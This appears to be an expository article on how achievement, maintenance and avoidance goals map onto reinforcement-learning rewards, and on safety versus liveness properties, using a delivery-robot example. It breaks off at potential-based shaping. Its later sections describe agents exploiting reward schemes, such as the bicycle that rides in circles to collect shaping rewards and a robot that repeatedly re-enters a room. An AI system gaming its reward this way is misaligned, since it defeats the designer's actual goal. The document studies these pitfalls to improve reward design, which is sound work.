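# Achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals in reward design, and the distinction between safety and liveness

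## Three kinds of goal and how a learning agent is rewarded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. A human designer writes the rule that determines the rewards, and this rule is the designer's main way of influencing what the agent does.

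Designers' goals for such an agent mostly take one of three forms. An achievement goal requires a condition to hold at some time, a maintenance goal requires the agent to keep a condition true, and an avoidance goal requires that a condition never hold. Researchers who verify computer programs use a related distinction between safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). This distinction helps explain why some goals are easy to turn into rewards and others are not.

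A delivery robot in an office building might have to reach a certain room, keep its battery above 20%, and stay out of the stairwell, where it would fall. These are achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals, respectively.

### The robot's decision problem

Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a starting state. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. If the robot's floor has 40 cells and the battery gauge reads whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 40 × 101 = 4,040 states. The robot can move in one of four directions or stay put, which charges the battery if the robot is on the charging dock.

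For each state s and action a, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′. A move north might succeed with probability 0.95 and fail with probability 0.05, leaving the robot in place because its wheels slipped. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, so the battery level has to be part of the state. Without it, a robot with a full battery and one with a nearly flat battery in the same corridor cell would be in the same state, although their futures differ.

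A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities. It tries actions, sees which states and rewards follow, and works towards a policy that gets more reward.

"More" needs a definition, because the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on may never stop. There are two common ones:

- The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps ahead counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.
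- The average reward is the limit of (r₀ + … + r₍T−1₎)/T as the number of steps T grows. A robot that earns 1 for each parcel and delivers one every 20 steps has an average reward of 0.05. A reward that arrives only once, or only a thousand times, averages out to zero.

Slipping wheels make the rewards random, so designers compare policies by the expected value of either quantity.

Tasks also differ in whether they end. An episodic task ends at a terminal event, such as the robot's arrival in the room. No reward follows that event, and the robot starts again. A continuing task has no terminal event, so the robot works in the building indefinitely, making deliveries and recharging between them. Average reward suits continuing tasks, while the discounted return works for both kinds.

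### Goals as conditions on a trace

Goals refer to facts such as "the robot is in the room" rather than to one of 4,040 numbered states, so the designer attaches labels to states. Three labels are enough here: *room* for states in which the robot is in the target room, *charged* for those in which the battery is above 20%, and *stairs* for those in which the robot is in the stairwell. Each run produces a sequence of states and a corresponding sequence of label sets, either of which is called a trace. For example, a trace that begins {charged}, {charged}, {charged, room} describes a robot that spends two steps in a corridor and then reaches the room, with its battery above 20% throughout. Traces are infinite by convention, and an episode that ends can be made into an infinite trace by repeating its last label set forever.

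Linear temporal logic is a notation for conditions on traces. It adds a few operators to the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, define three of them exactly. At step i of a trace:

- F p ("eventually p") holds if p holds at some step k ≥ i.
- G p ("always p") holds if p holds at every step k ≥ i.
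- p U q ("p until q") holds if q holds at some step k ≥ i and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, k.

All three include the present step. Unlike p U q, the "weak until", p W q, does not require that q ever become true. It is short for (p U q) ∨ G p. In the 2001 survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde reads W as "always in the future unless".

| Formula | A trace on which it is true | A trace on which it is false |
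|---|---|---|
| F room | {charged}, {charged}, {charged, room}, then {charged} for ever | {charged} for ever |
| G charged | {charged} for ever | {charged}, {charged}, { }, then {charged} for ever |
| charged U room | {charged}, {charged}, {room}, then { } for ever | {charged} for ever |
| charged W room | {charged} for ever | {charged}, { }, {charged, room}, then {charged} for ever |

A robot that parks on its charger and never leaves produces the trace {charged} forever. That trace satisfies *charged* W *room* but not *charged* U *room*, because only U requires the robot to reach the room. Neither formula constrains the battery after the robot arrives.

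The operators also nest. G F p (recurrence) holds when p is true infinitely often. For example, G F *room* describes a robot that keeps coming back to the room. F G p (persistence) holds when, from some time on, p is always true. F G *charged* allows the battery to go flat any number of times, provided that it eventually stays charged.

In this notation, the robot's achievement goal is F *room*, its maintenance goal is G *charged*, and its avoidance goal is G ¬*stairs*. The full task is the conjunction of all three. If the episode ends on delivery, the robot meets the maintenance goal as long as its battery lasts for one trip. In a continuing task, it has to keep returning to the charger indefinitely.

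Avoidance and maintenance goals have the same logical form, because G ¬*stairs* is G p with "not in the stairwell" as p. They differ in what happens when the robot does nothing. A battery runs down by itself, so the robot must keep acting to hold it above 20%, but a robot in a corridor can stay out of the stairwell by standing still. The distinction is not sharp, since one could also say "never let the battery fall to 20%", but it matters when deciding what to reward.

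### Where the classification comes from

The three kinds of goal come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system must do before anyone builds it. Van Lamsweerde credits the classification to *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition* (Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas, 1993). It is part of a method called KAOS, which has four goal patterns. According to *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005), a Maintain goal requires that a property always holds, an Avoid goal that it never holds, an Achieve goal that it eventually holds, and a Cease goal that it eventually stops holding. A Cease goal is an Achieve goal for the opposite property, so three kinds are enough to cover all four patterns. Matulevičius and Heymans also noted that the KAOS documents left open whether the list of patterns was complete.

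In van Lamsweerde's account, Achieve and Cease goals generate behaviour, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict it. The formulas in his survey are a little richer than F p and G p, because each has a trigger P:

- Achieve: G(P → F Q), so that whenever P holds, Q follows sooner or later.
- Maintain: G(P → Q).
- Avoid: G(P → ¬Q).

His main case is the train control system of the San Francisco Bay Area. One Maintain goal is that a train on a track segment stays within the segment's speed limit, and one Avoid goal is that no train enters a closed gate. If P is always true, the Maintain and Avoid formulas simplify to G Q and G ¬Q. The Achieve formula becomes G F Q rather than F Q, because the obligation starts again every time P holds. A robot that serves a stream of requests has this kind of goal, G(request → F *room*), and a single delivery does not satisfy it.

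The survey also shows how the kinds depend on one another. In a simpler train example, a train on block b of the track must eventually reach block b+1. Two of the subgoals are that the signal for block b+1 eventually turns to "go", and that a train on block b while the signal shows "go" eventually moves on. A third is needed because the train might leave block b in some other way before the signal turns. A standard refinement pattern supplies it as a Maintain goal, that the train stays on block b unless it reaches block b+1, written On(b) W On(b+1). In the Bay Area case, the dependence is between the two restrictive kinds, Maintain and Avoid. Asking why each train must keep its worst-case stopping distance from the train in front leads the analyst to an Avoid goal, no collisions.

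Researchers in agent programming, who build languages for software agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, have a similar list that omits avoidance. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) reviewed the goal types in those languages and proposed that a goal is a set of preferred courses of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. For a computational system, these courses of events can be traces, so an achievement goal for φ is F φ and a maintenance goal is G φ. Their taxonomy separates goals about a single state, such as achievement, from goals about many states, namely maintenance. Avoidance would have to count as maintaining the absence of a condition.

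Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also list two weaker forms of maintenance. In the first, φ U ψ, the agent maintains φ only until ψ holds. In the second, the reactive form G(¬φ → F φ), the agent waits until φ fails and then restores it. The reactive formula is equivalent to the recurrence G F φ and is much weaker than G φ. A robot that lets its battery sink to 5% every afternoon and recharges every evening satisfies the reactive goal but violates the strict one. Dastani and colleagues contrast the reactive form with a proactive one, in which the agent foresees the lapse and prevents it. "Maintenance goal" without a qualifier is best kept for the strict form, G φ.

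Many practical goals mix the kinds. Dastani and colleagues describe an assistant that must get a meeting into everyone's calendar and then keep the participants available until the meeting takes place: F(scheduled ∧ (available U occurs)). In another of their examples, the assistant must not book travel until someone approves the budget, which they write as ¬book U approved. Read strictly, this formula fails if approval never comes, even if the assistant books nothing. They expect it to accompany a goal to book the trip, where also requiring approval to come does little harm, but a prohibition on its own would need W, which their language lacks.

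Other work keeps prohibitions separate from goals. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) use only achievement goals, which they describe as the most common type in the agent literature. They express prohibitions as norms, each with a penalty. In their earthquake scenario, the agent gains 18 for organising a survivors' camp and loses 5 if it builds a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. It chooses the plan with the highest total. A plan that organises the camp but breaks the rule still scores 13, and Shams and colleagues accept that the best plan may violate a norm.

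### A condition on the whole, a number at each step

The robot's three goals are conditions on a whole trace. A trace either meets a goal or does not, and because transitions are random, each policy has some probability of meeting it. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number for a single step, and the agent maximises a sum or an average of these numbers. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the way the whole scheme of rewards ranks policies, and doubling every reward leaves that ranking unchanged. A designer therefore has to check whether the policies ranked highest are also the ones most likely to meet the goal.

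A policy with a higher expected return may be less likely to meet the goal. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step with the battery above 20%, with γ = 0.9. A policy that always keeps the battery above 20% has a return of 10. Under policy A, the battery dips below 20% for exactly one step, step 50, in every run. This lowers the return by 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, to about 9.995. Under policy B, the battery stays above 20% forever in 99 runs out of 100, but in the remaining run it fails at the first step and never recovers. B's expected return is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The agent will therefore choose A, which meets G *charged* with probability 0, over B, which meets it with probability 0.99. Average reward also favours A, which scores 1, the same as a policy that never lets the battery dip, while B scores 0.99.

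KAOS has a separate type for goals that can be met to different degrees. Van Lamsweerde calls these Optimize goals. They compare behaviours by how well they serve a soft property, meaning one without a clear-cut test of success. A return has the form of an Optimize goal. Rewarding an achievement, maintenance or avoidance goal therefore means expressing a yes-or-no condition as a matter of degree, and the battery example shows how much of the original goal can be lost as a result.

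Rewards are also harder to design when a goal depends on the past. Abel and Ho describe a Markov reward as one that depends only on the most recent state, not on the history. Suppose the robot must visit the room and then return to the dock. It should be rewarded for reaching the dock only if it has already been to the room, but its cell and battery level don't show whether it has. The designer has to add that information, either by hand, as an extra component of the state, or with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads the trace and gives rewards according to its own current state.

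## Which goals are safety properties and which are liveness properties

The robot's goals F *room*, G *charged* and G ¬*stairs* are all conditions on an infinite trace, but an observer sees only a finite part of one. If the robot enters the stairwell at step 30, G ¬*stairs* has failed, and nothing later can change that. If the robot hasn't reached the room by step 30, it may still reach it later and satisfy F *room*. The distinction between safety and liveness is based on this difference.

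### Two kinds of proof

Lamport (1977) introduced the two terms to the study of program correctness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, a paper about programs in which several processes run concurrently. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and a consumer takes them out. A safety property here is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Termination, given correct input, is a liveness property of a program.

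In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport explains that he was generalising Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs. Floyd had proved partial correctness (if the program stops, its result is right) and termination. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed the wider notions of what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. The same need arises with a robot that works in a building indefinitely.

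Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. In the buffer example, the invariant is that the number of messages stays between 0 and b. For the robot, G ¬*stairs* follows if no action the policy takes can lead from a permitted cell into the stairwell. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. A proof of F *room* might use the robot's distance to the room, which shrinks with every successful move.

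Slipping wheels complicate the proof of F *room*. On one conceivable trace, they slip at every step forever and the robot never arrives. The chance of n slips in a row is 0.05ⁿ, so this trace has probability zero, but the proof still has to exclude it explicitly. Lamport met the same problem with executions in which one process takes every step and the others never run. His safety proofs could allow these executions, but his liveness proofs had to exclude them.

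### The exact definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that later work relies on. In it, a property is any set of infinite traces. Let α be a finite beginning, β an infinite continuation, and αβ the trace formed by joining them.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β. Such an α is called a bad prefix.
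- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

The "bad thing" that a safety property rules out must happen at an identifiable point and be impossible to remedy afterward. The "good thing" that a liveness property requires need not happen at any one point. For example, if a process must make progress infinitely often, no single step accomplishes that.

Alpern and Schneider argued that no broader definition of liveness would make sense. If some finite sequence α had no continuation in P, then α would be a bad thing that P forbids, and P would be at least partly a safety property. They also considered narrower definitions. One, uniform liveness, requires a single continuation β that works after every α. It leaves out a condition such as "if A holds at the start, B eventually holds forever; otherwise B eventually stops holding forever", because the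 right continuation depends on how the trace began. Another, absolute liveness, requires that a trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite sequence is put in front of it.

Alpern and Schneider conceded that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined. Dederichs and Weber later criticised the definition for its breadth. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, a 1991 reply, granted that arbitrary liveness properties are "problematic" but attributed this to the nature of liveness rather than its definition.

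The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the environment makes impossible. F *room* is therefore a liveness property even if a robot that falls down the stairs breaks and can never reach the room, because the definition still allows *stairs* to be followed by *room*. This matters in reinforcement learning because an agent can ruin its chance of meeting a liveness goal without producing a bad prefix for that goal. If the designer wants a monitor to flag the fall itself as a violation, the specification also needs G ¬*stairs*.

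### Where the three goals fall

F *room* is a liveness property, because any finite beginning can be followed by a state in which the robot is in the room. G *charged* and G ¬*stairs* are safety properties, because the first step at which the battery is at or below 20%, or the robot is in the stairwell, completes a bad prefix.

Logic therefore does not distinguish maintenance goals from avoidance goals. Whether an agent can meet such a goal by standing still depends on the environment, not the goal's wording. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge where people may be standing. Others may fall into the water and soon drown unless the agent pulls them out. "Never push anyone off the bridge" and "never let anyone drown" are both avoidance goals in form, but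 an agent that stands still satisfies the first and may violate the second. Dargasz finds it debatable whether to treat the rescue as a constraint at all, since it requires the agent to drop its delivery for another task.

F *room* is also a co-safety property, which means that whenever a trace satisfies it, some finite beginning of the trace is enough to prove this. Here, that beginning ends with the robot's arrival. The negation of a co-safety property is a safety property, in this case G ¬*room*. The recurrence goal G F *room* is a liveness property but not a co-safety property, because no finite number of visits proves that there will be infinitely many. Conversely, *charged* U *room* is a co-safety property but not a liveness property. The robot's arrival with its battery charged up to that point proves it true, but a battery failure before the robot arrives makes it permanently false.

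A finite trace can refute a strict maintenance or avoidance goal, such as G *charged*, but never confirm it. One drop to 20% refutes it, but even after a year of logs with the battery above 20% at every step, the charge may still fall to 20% in the next minute. An achievement goal, such as F *room*, is confirmed by one arrival, but no finite trace can refute it, because a year of wandering does not rule out a later arrival. A finite trace can neither confirm nor refute G F *room*.

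### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property combined

The robot's full task, F *room* ∧ G *charged* ∧ G ¬*stairs*, is a conjunction of safety and liveness properties, but is itself neither. A robot that parks on its charger forever violates the task without producing a bad prefix, so the task is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because a visit to the stairwell is a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

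The proof uses the smallest safety property that contains P, written cl(P). It consists of the traces whose every finite beginning can be continued to some trace in P. Three checks confirm that this is the right set:

1. It contains P, because a trace in P is itself a continuation of each of its beginnings.
2. It is a safety property. If a trace is outside cl(P), it has a beginning that no continuation brings into P. Every other trace with that beginning is outside cl(P) for the same reason, so the beginning is a bad prefix.
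3. It is the smallest. Suppose Q is a safety property that contains P, and take any trace outside Q. The trace has a bad prefix for Q, and no continuation of that prefix is in Q, so none is in P. The trace is therefore outside cl(P) too, which means that cl(P) lies within Q.

Let L = P ∪ ¬cl(P), where ¬cl(P) is the set of traces outside cl(P). L is a liveness property because every finite α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If no continuation is in P, then every continuation of α is outside cl(P) and so is in L.

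It remains to intersect the two sets:

cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)) = P ∪ ∅ = P.

So P is the intersection of the safety property cl(P) and the liveness property L.

The proof has a geometric interpretation, which Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. In it, two traces are close together if they agree for a long time from the start. As n increases, the traces on which the robot stays charged for n steps and then enters the room approach a trace on which it stays charged forever and never enters. Each of these traces satisfies F *room*, but the trace they approach does not.

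A set of traces is closed if it contains every trace that its members approach in this way, and the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. The closure cl(P) is P together with all the traces that its members approach. A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every trace, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. A set is open if each member has a finite beginning whose continuations are all in the set, and the co-safety properties are exactly the open sets. A set that is both closed and dense contains every trace, so the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every trace satisfies.

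The formula *charged* U *room* shows the split at work. Its closure adds the traces on which the robot stays charged forever and never arrives, and the result is *charged* W *room*. The proof's L then excludes only those added traces. A simpler liveness property, F *room*, also works:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q.

If p W q holds, then either p U q holds or p holds forever. In the second case, F q guarantees that q eventually holds, and p holds until then, so p U q holds too. The choice of liveness part is therefore not unique.

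The conjunction F q ∧ G p has the same liveness part as p U q, namely F q, but a stricter safety part. G p requires p to stay true forever, while p W q requires it only until q becomes true. A robot that reaches the room and then runs out of charge can satisfy *charged* U *room*, but it violates F *room* ∧ G *charged*. The until-formula is enough if somebody will carry the robot back.

In other applications, the system must keep avoiding unsafe states after it reaches its goal. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to steer one spacecraft to another. The spacecraft must eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around its target, and its speed must never exceed a limit that falls from about 0.21 metres per second at 5 metres from the target to 0.2 at the target. Their general definition of such tasks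 forbids unsafe states at all times, including after arrival. Other work calls tasks of this kind reach-always-avoid problems.

A designer can combine two prohibitions and still have a safety property, but two liveness goals may be impossible to satisfy together. "Eventually stay on the dock forever" and "eventually stay in the room forever" are both liveness properties, but if the dock is outside the room, no trace satisfies both. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

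Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states. Take two states a and b, and any property P, such as G *charged*. One liveness property is "P holds, or the trace ends in a repeated forever", and the other is "P holds, or the trace ends in b repeated forever". No trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both properties must satisfy P. A specification made up entirely of liveness goals can therefore still contain a prohibition.

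### Four readings of "maintain"

An instruction to maintain the battery can have at least four meanings, which include both safety and liveness properties. In the table, F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps.

| Reading | Formula | Class | What violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never let p lapse | G p | Safety | One step without p |
| Restore p within k steps | G(¬p → F≤k p) | Safety | k + 1 steps in a row without p |
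| Restore p after every lapse | G F p | Liveness | A lapse that never ends |
| Reach p, then hold it | F G p | Liveness | Infinitely many steps without p |

The version with a time limit ranges in strength between strict maintenance and recurrence. With k = 0, it is the same as G p. Larger values of k make it weaker, but no fixed k makes it as weak as G F p. If the robot's battery is low for one step, later for two, then for three, and so on, the robot still recovers every time and satisfies G F *charged*. But the low periods eventually exceed any fixed limit.

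"Reach, then hold" is also a different goal. A battery that stays low for a month and then stays charged forever satisfies F G *charged* but breaks any limit shorter than a month. One that dips for a single step every hour, forever, satisfies the version with k = 1 but violates F G *charged*.

The distinction between reactive and proactive maintenance is separate from the classification in this table, because it concerns when the agent acts. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, introduce maintenance goals as safety properties that the agent ought to preserve, such as a Mars robot's goal of keeping its fuel above a threshold. They then work with reactive maintenance goals, which they express with the liveness formula G F p. They report that almost all agent platforms built on beliefs, goals and plans, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, support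 only the reactive kind.

Reactive maintenance goals are appealing partly because they can require less computation. Yadav and Sardina gave an algorithm that checks what a group of agents can bring about. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals for achievement goals, but stays polynomial for reactive maintenance goals. An achievement goal disappears once the agent has achieved it, so the algorithm must track which goals are still open. A reactive maintenance goal is active exactly when its condition is false, so the current state determines whether it is active.

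*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* combines the two mechanisms. Each maintenance goal has a condition m to keep true, a success condition and a failure condition. When an agent believes that m is false, it adopts an achievement goal to restore m. A separate lookahead mechanism, which the designer supplies, can also warn the agent that m will become false unless it acts. The paper takes this idea from *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006).

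A purely reactive agent cannot guarantee G p, because it acts only after a violation. It can come close if the designer sets its trigger early. Suppose every attempted move uses 1% of the delivery robot's battery and the charging dock is ten moves away. If the robot turns back at 31%, it arrives at 21% provided its wheels never slip, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it turns back at 35%, it can slip four times and still arrive in time, and the chance of arriving too late drops to about 0.04%. Over 1,000 such trips, however, the chance of at least one lapse is still about 35%, and in a continuing task, where the trips never end, the robot meets G *charged* with probability zero for any fixed margin of this sort. A designer who accepts occasional lapses probably wants a different reading, such as restoration within k steps.

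### A deadline turns achievement into safety

F *room* has no bad prefix because the robot can always reach the room later. Adding a deadline makes the goal a safety property. F≤100 *room* requires the robot to reach the room within 100 steps, so a trace with no arrival by step 100 has violated it, whatever follows. It is also still a co-safety property, since arriving in time satisfies the goal whatever happens afterwards. An observer therefore knows by step 100 at the latest whether the robot has succeeded.

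Dargasz makes the same point with the bridge example. If people in the water drown after a short time, rescuing them before they drown is a safety property, and a designer can express it as a constraint by attaching a cost to every drowning. Dargasz then changes the scenario so that people in the water do not drown but cannot get out by themselves. The agent still has a duty to pull them out eventually, but safety constraints alone cannot enforce that duty because no finite sequence of states violates it.

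To enforce a deadline, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Dargasz suggests including in the state how much longer each person can stay afloat. For the delivery robot, a timer that counts down from 100 to 0 multiplies the number of states by 101, from 4,040 to 408,040. The deadline then becomes an ordinary avoidance goal of never being in a state where the timer has run out and the robot has not visited the room. The state must also record whether the robot has visited the room, which at most doubles the number of states.

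The same method works for every safety property. Lamport notes that one can express any of them as an invariant, a condition on single states, by adding variables to the program. In his example, the added variable records whether the input was correct at the start. With enough memory in the state, every safety goal becomes an instruction to stay out of certain states, although the memory may have to be large.

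Designers also add deadlines, often without intending to, when they train agents in episodes of limited length, as they usually do. If every episode stops after 500 steps, the agent trains on F≤500 *room*, even if the designer wrote F *room*. Dargasz points out that agents often have to work continuously once deployed, and that liveness properties may then become relevant. A designer also cannot tell from a 500-step episode whether a robot will keep returning to the room or stop after its tenth visit.

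### Narrower and looser uses of "liveness"

Some authors use "liveness" more narrowly than Alpern and Schneider. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Owicki and Lamport informally describe a liveness property as one asserting that execution eventually reaches a desirable state. Mandal and colleagues define liveness this way, as F p, and safety as G p, where p is a condition on single states. Their definitions suit the docking task but leave out recurrence and persistence, so proving "liveness" in their sense does not necessarily show that a robot will keep coming back.

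Others apply the word "liveness" to safety properties. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) describe their liveness property as a requirement that the system's state keep changing. In their examples, a robot's speed should always stay above a certain value, and a laser scanner should always rotate. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step for every monitored quantity above its threshold.

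The speed requirement, G(speed > c), is a strict maintenance goal and therefore a safety property, since a single step at which the robot is too slow violates it permanently. Alpern and Schneider gave the same classification to a similar requirement, that a variable differ in any two successive states. The corresponding liveness property would be that the robot moves infinitely often, G F *moving*, which allows it to stop for any length of time as long as it always starts again.

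## Rewarding an achievement goal

F *room* is a co-safety property, so entering the room once satisfies it, whatever the robot does afterward. The designer can therefore attach a reward to that event. In the standard scheme, the robot receives a reward of 1 when it enters the room, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step.

Let T be the step at which the robot arrives, counting the start as step 0. Only one term of the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is then different from zero, so the return is γ^T. If the robot never arrives, the return is 0, which fits the convention that γ^T = 0 when T is infinite. Because the wheels slip at random, T varies from run to run, and the agent maximises the expected value:

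E[γ^T] = P(arrival) × E[γ^T | arrival].

F *room* concerns only the first factor, the probability of arrival. The second factor measures speed, since it is close to 1 for quick arrivals and close to 0 for very late ones. The agent maximises the product, so it will give up some reliability for speed, and γ determines how much.

Suppose that an outside event ends the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. The run then lasts at least t steps with probability γ^t, so E[γ^T] is also the probability that the robot arrives before the event. With γ = 0.99, the event occurs after 100 steps on average. The agent therefore plans as if it had limited time, even though F *room* sets no deadline.

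### A fast gamble against a sure route

Suppose a sliding door next to the robot leads straight into the room. Going through it takes one step and works 90% of the time. Otherwise the door jams and traps the robot permanently. The robot can also go round by the corridor, which takes exactly 20 steps and never fails.

With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the door and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 for the corridor. The agent takes the door, although the corridor meets the goal with certainty. It takes the corridor only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, or equivalently γ¹⁹ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9945.

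A larger goal reward makes no difference here, because raising the reward for arrival from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the value of both routes by 1,000, and the door still has the higher value. Raising γ helps, but the value needed depends on the building. If the corridor took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9995. No single discount factor is high enough for every environment.

With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of arrival, so the corridor is the better choice at any length. But delay no longer lowers the return. Wherever the robot can be sure of arriving eventually, setting off now and waiting another step both have a value of 1. An agent that breaks this tie by waiting can wait at every step and never arrive.

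Discounting also affects the choice between equally reliable routes. A third route could take either 1 step or 41 steps, with equal probability. Its average of 21 steps is longer than the corridor's 20, but at γ = 0.99 it is worth (0.99 + 0.662)/2 ≈ 0.826, slightly more than the corridor. The agent gains more from the early arrival than it loses from the late one, because γ^t falls more slowly as t grows.

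### Charging for each step instead

A designer can instead give the robot a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives and no reward for arriving. Without discounting, the return is −T, so the robot minimises its expected arrival time. It now prefers the corridor to the third route. It also rejects the door, because a 10% chance of receiving −1 per step forever makes the expected return −∞.

| Scheme | Door | Corridor | Third route |
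|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Reward 1 on arrival, γ = 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost 1 per step, γ = 1 | −∞ | −20 | −21 |
| Cost 1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −10.9 | −18.2 | −17.4 |

The infinite cost becomes a problem when no route is perfectly safe. If the corridor also trapped the robot, but only once in a million runs, its expected cost would be infinite too, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it to the door. The usual theory rules this case out by assumption. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, state that in undiscounted problems the agent must eventually reach a final state with probability 1, whatever policy it follows and wherever it starts. A problem in which the robot can park on its charger forever does not satisfy this condition.

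Discounting keeps the cost finite but removes the difference between the two schemes. A robot that arrives at step T accumulates a cost of 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The expected cost is therefore (1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), which is lowest exactly when E[γ^T] is highest. The door is again the best choice in the last row of the table. A step cost ranks reliability above speed only if it is undiscounted.

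### Why the reward should come only once

Now suppose that the room pays 1 on every entry and the episode continues. A robot that enters and stays there earns 1. One that steps out and back in earns 1 every second step. Counted from the first arrival, at γ = 0.99 this adds up to

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.

The agent will therefore keep crossing the threshold. The first entry already satisfies F *room*, and the later rewards encourage something closer to the recurrence goal G F *room*.

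Ending the episode on arrival prevents this. In a continuing task, where the robot has other work to do afterwards, the designer can instead use a reward machine with two states, "not yet visited" and "visited". The machine gives a reward of 1 when it moves from the first state to the second, and no reward after that.

Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe a language developed at Microsoft that makes this choice for the user. The user writes "reach" and a target range, and the software translates this into an F formula and generates the rewards. If the task needs doing only once, such as fetching a ball and dropping it somewhere, the episode can stop on success. For tasks such as maximising profit, the episode runs to its time limit and the agent keeps collecting rewards in the accepting state, which encourages it to stay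 there or return as often as possible. These repeated rewards suit a factory where profit should stay high throughout, but for a single delivery they would bring back the threshold problem. Zhao and Campos also define "reach" as getting to the target as quickly as possible, which is more than F requires.

### Sparse rewards and the circling bicycle

The reward on arrival has a practical drawback, sparsity. Until the robot first reaches the room, every run has a return of 0, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. Suppose the robot either advances one cell or stays put at each step in the corridor, with equal probability, and training episodes last 20 steps. It reaches a room 20 cells away only if it advances at every step, which happens about once in a million episodes.

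Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure by an agent learning to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that they first rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

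Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each move gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, moving forward gives +2 and moving backward still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and if it repeats this enough times, it collects more than the 100 at the goal.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe another way a bicycle can end up circling. If the designer adds a reward for staying balanced, the total earned from balancing may outweigh the reward for arrival, and turning towards the goal may risk a fall. According to the slides, adjusting the sizes of the two rewards could help but is tricky in practice.

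### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these failures. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, typically higher for states nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

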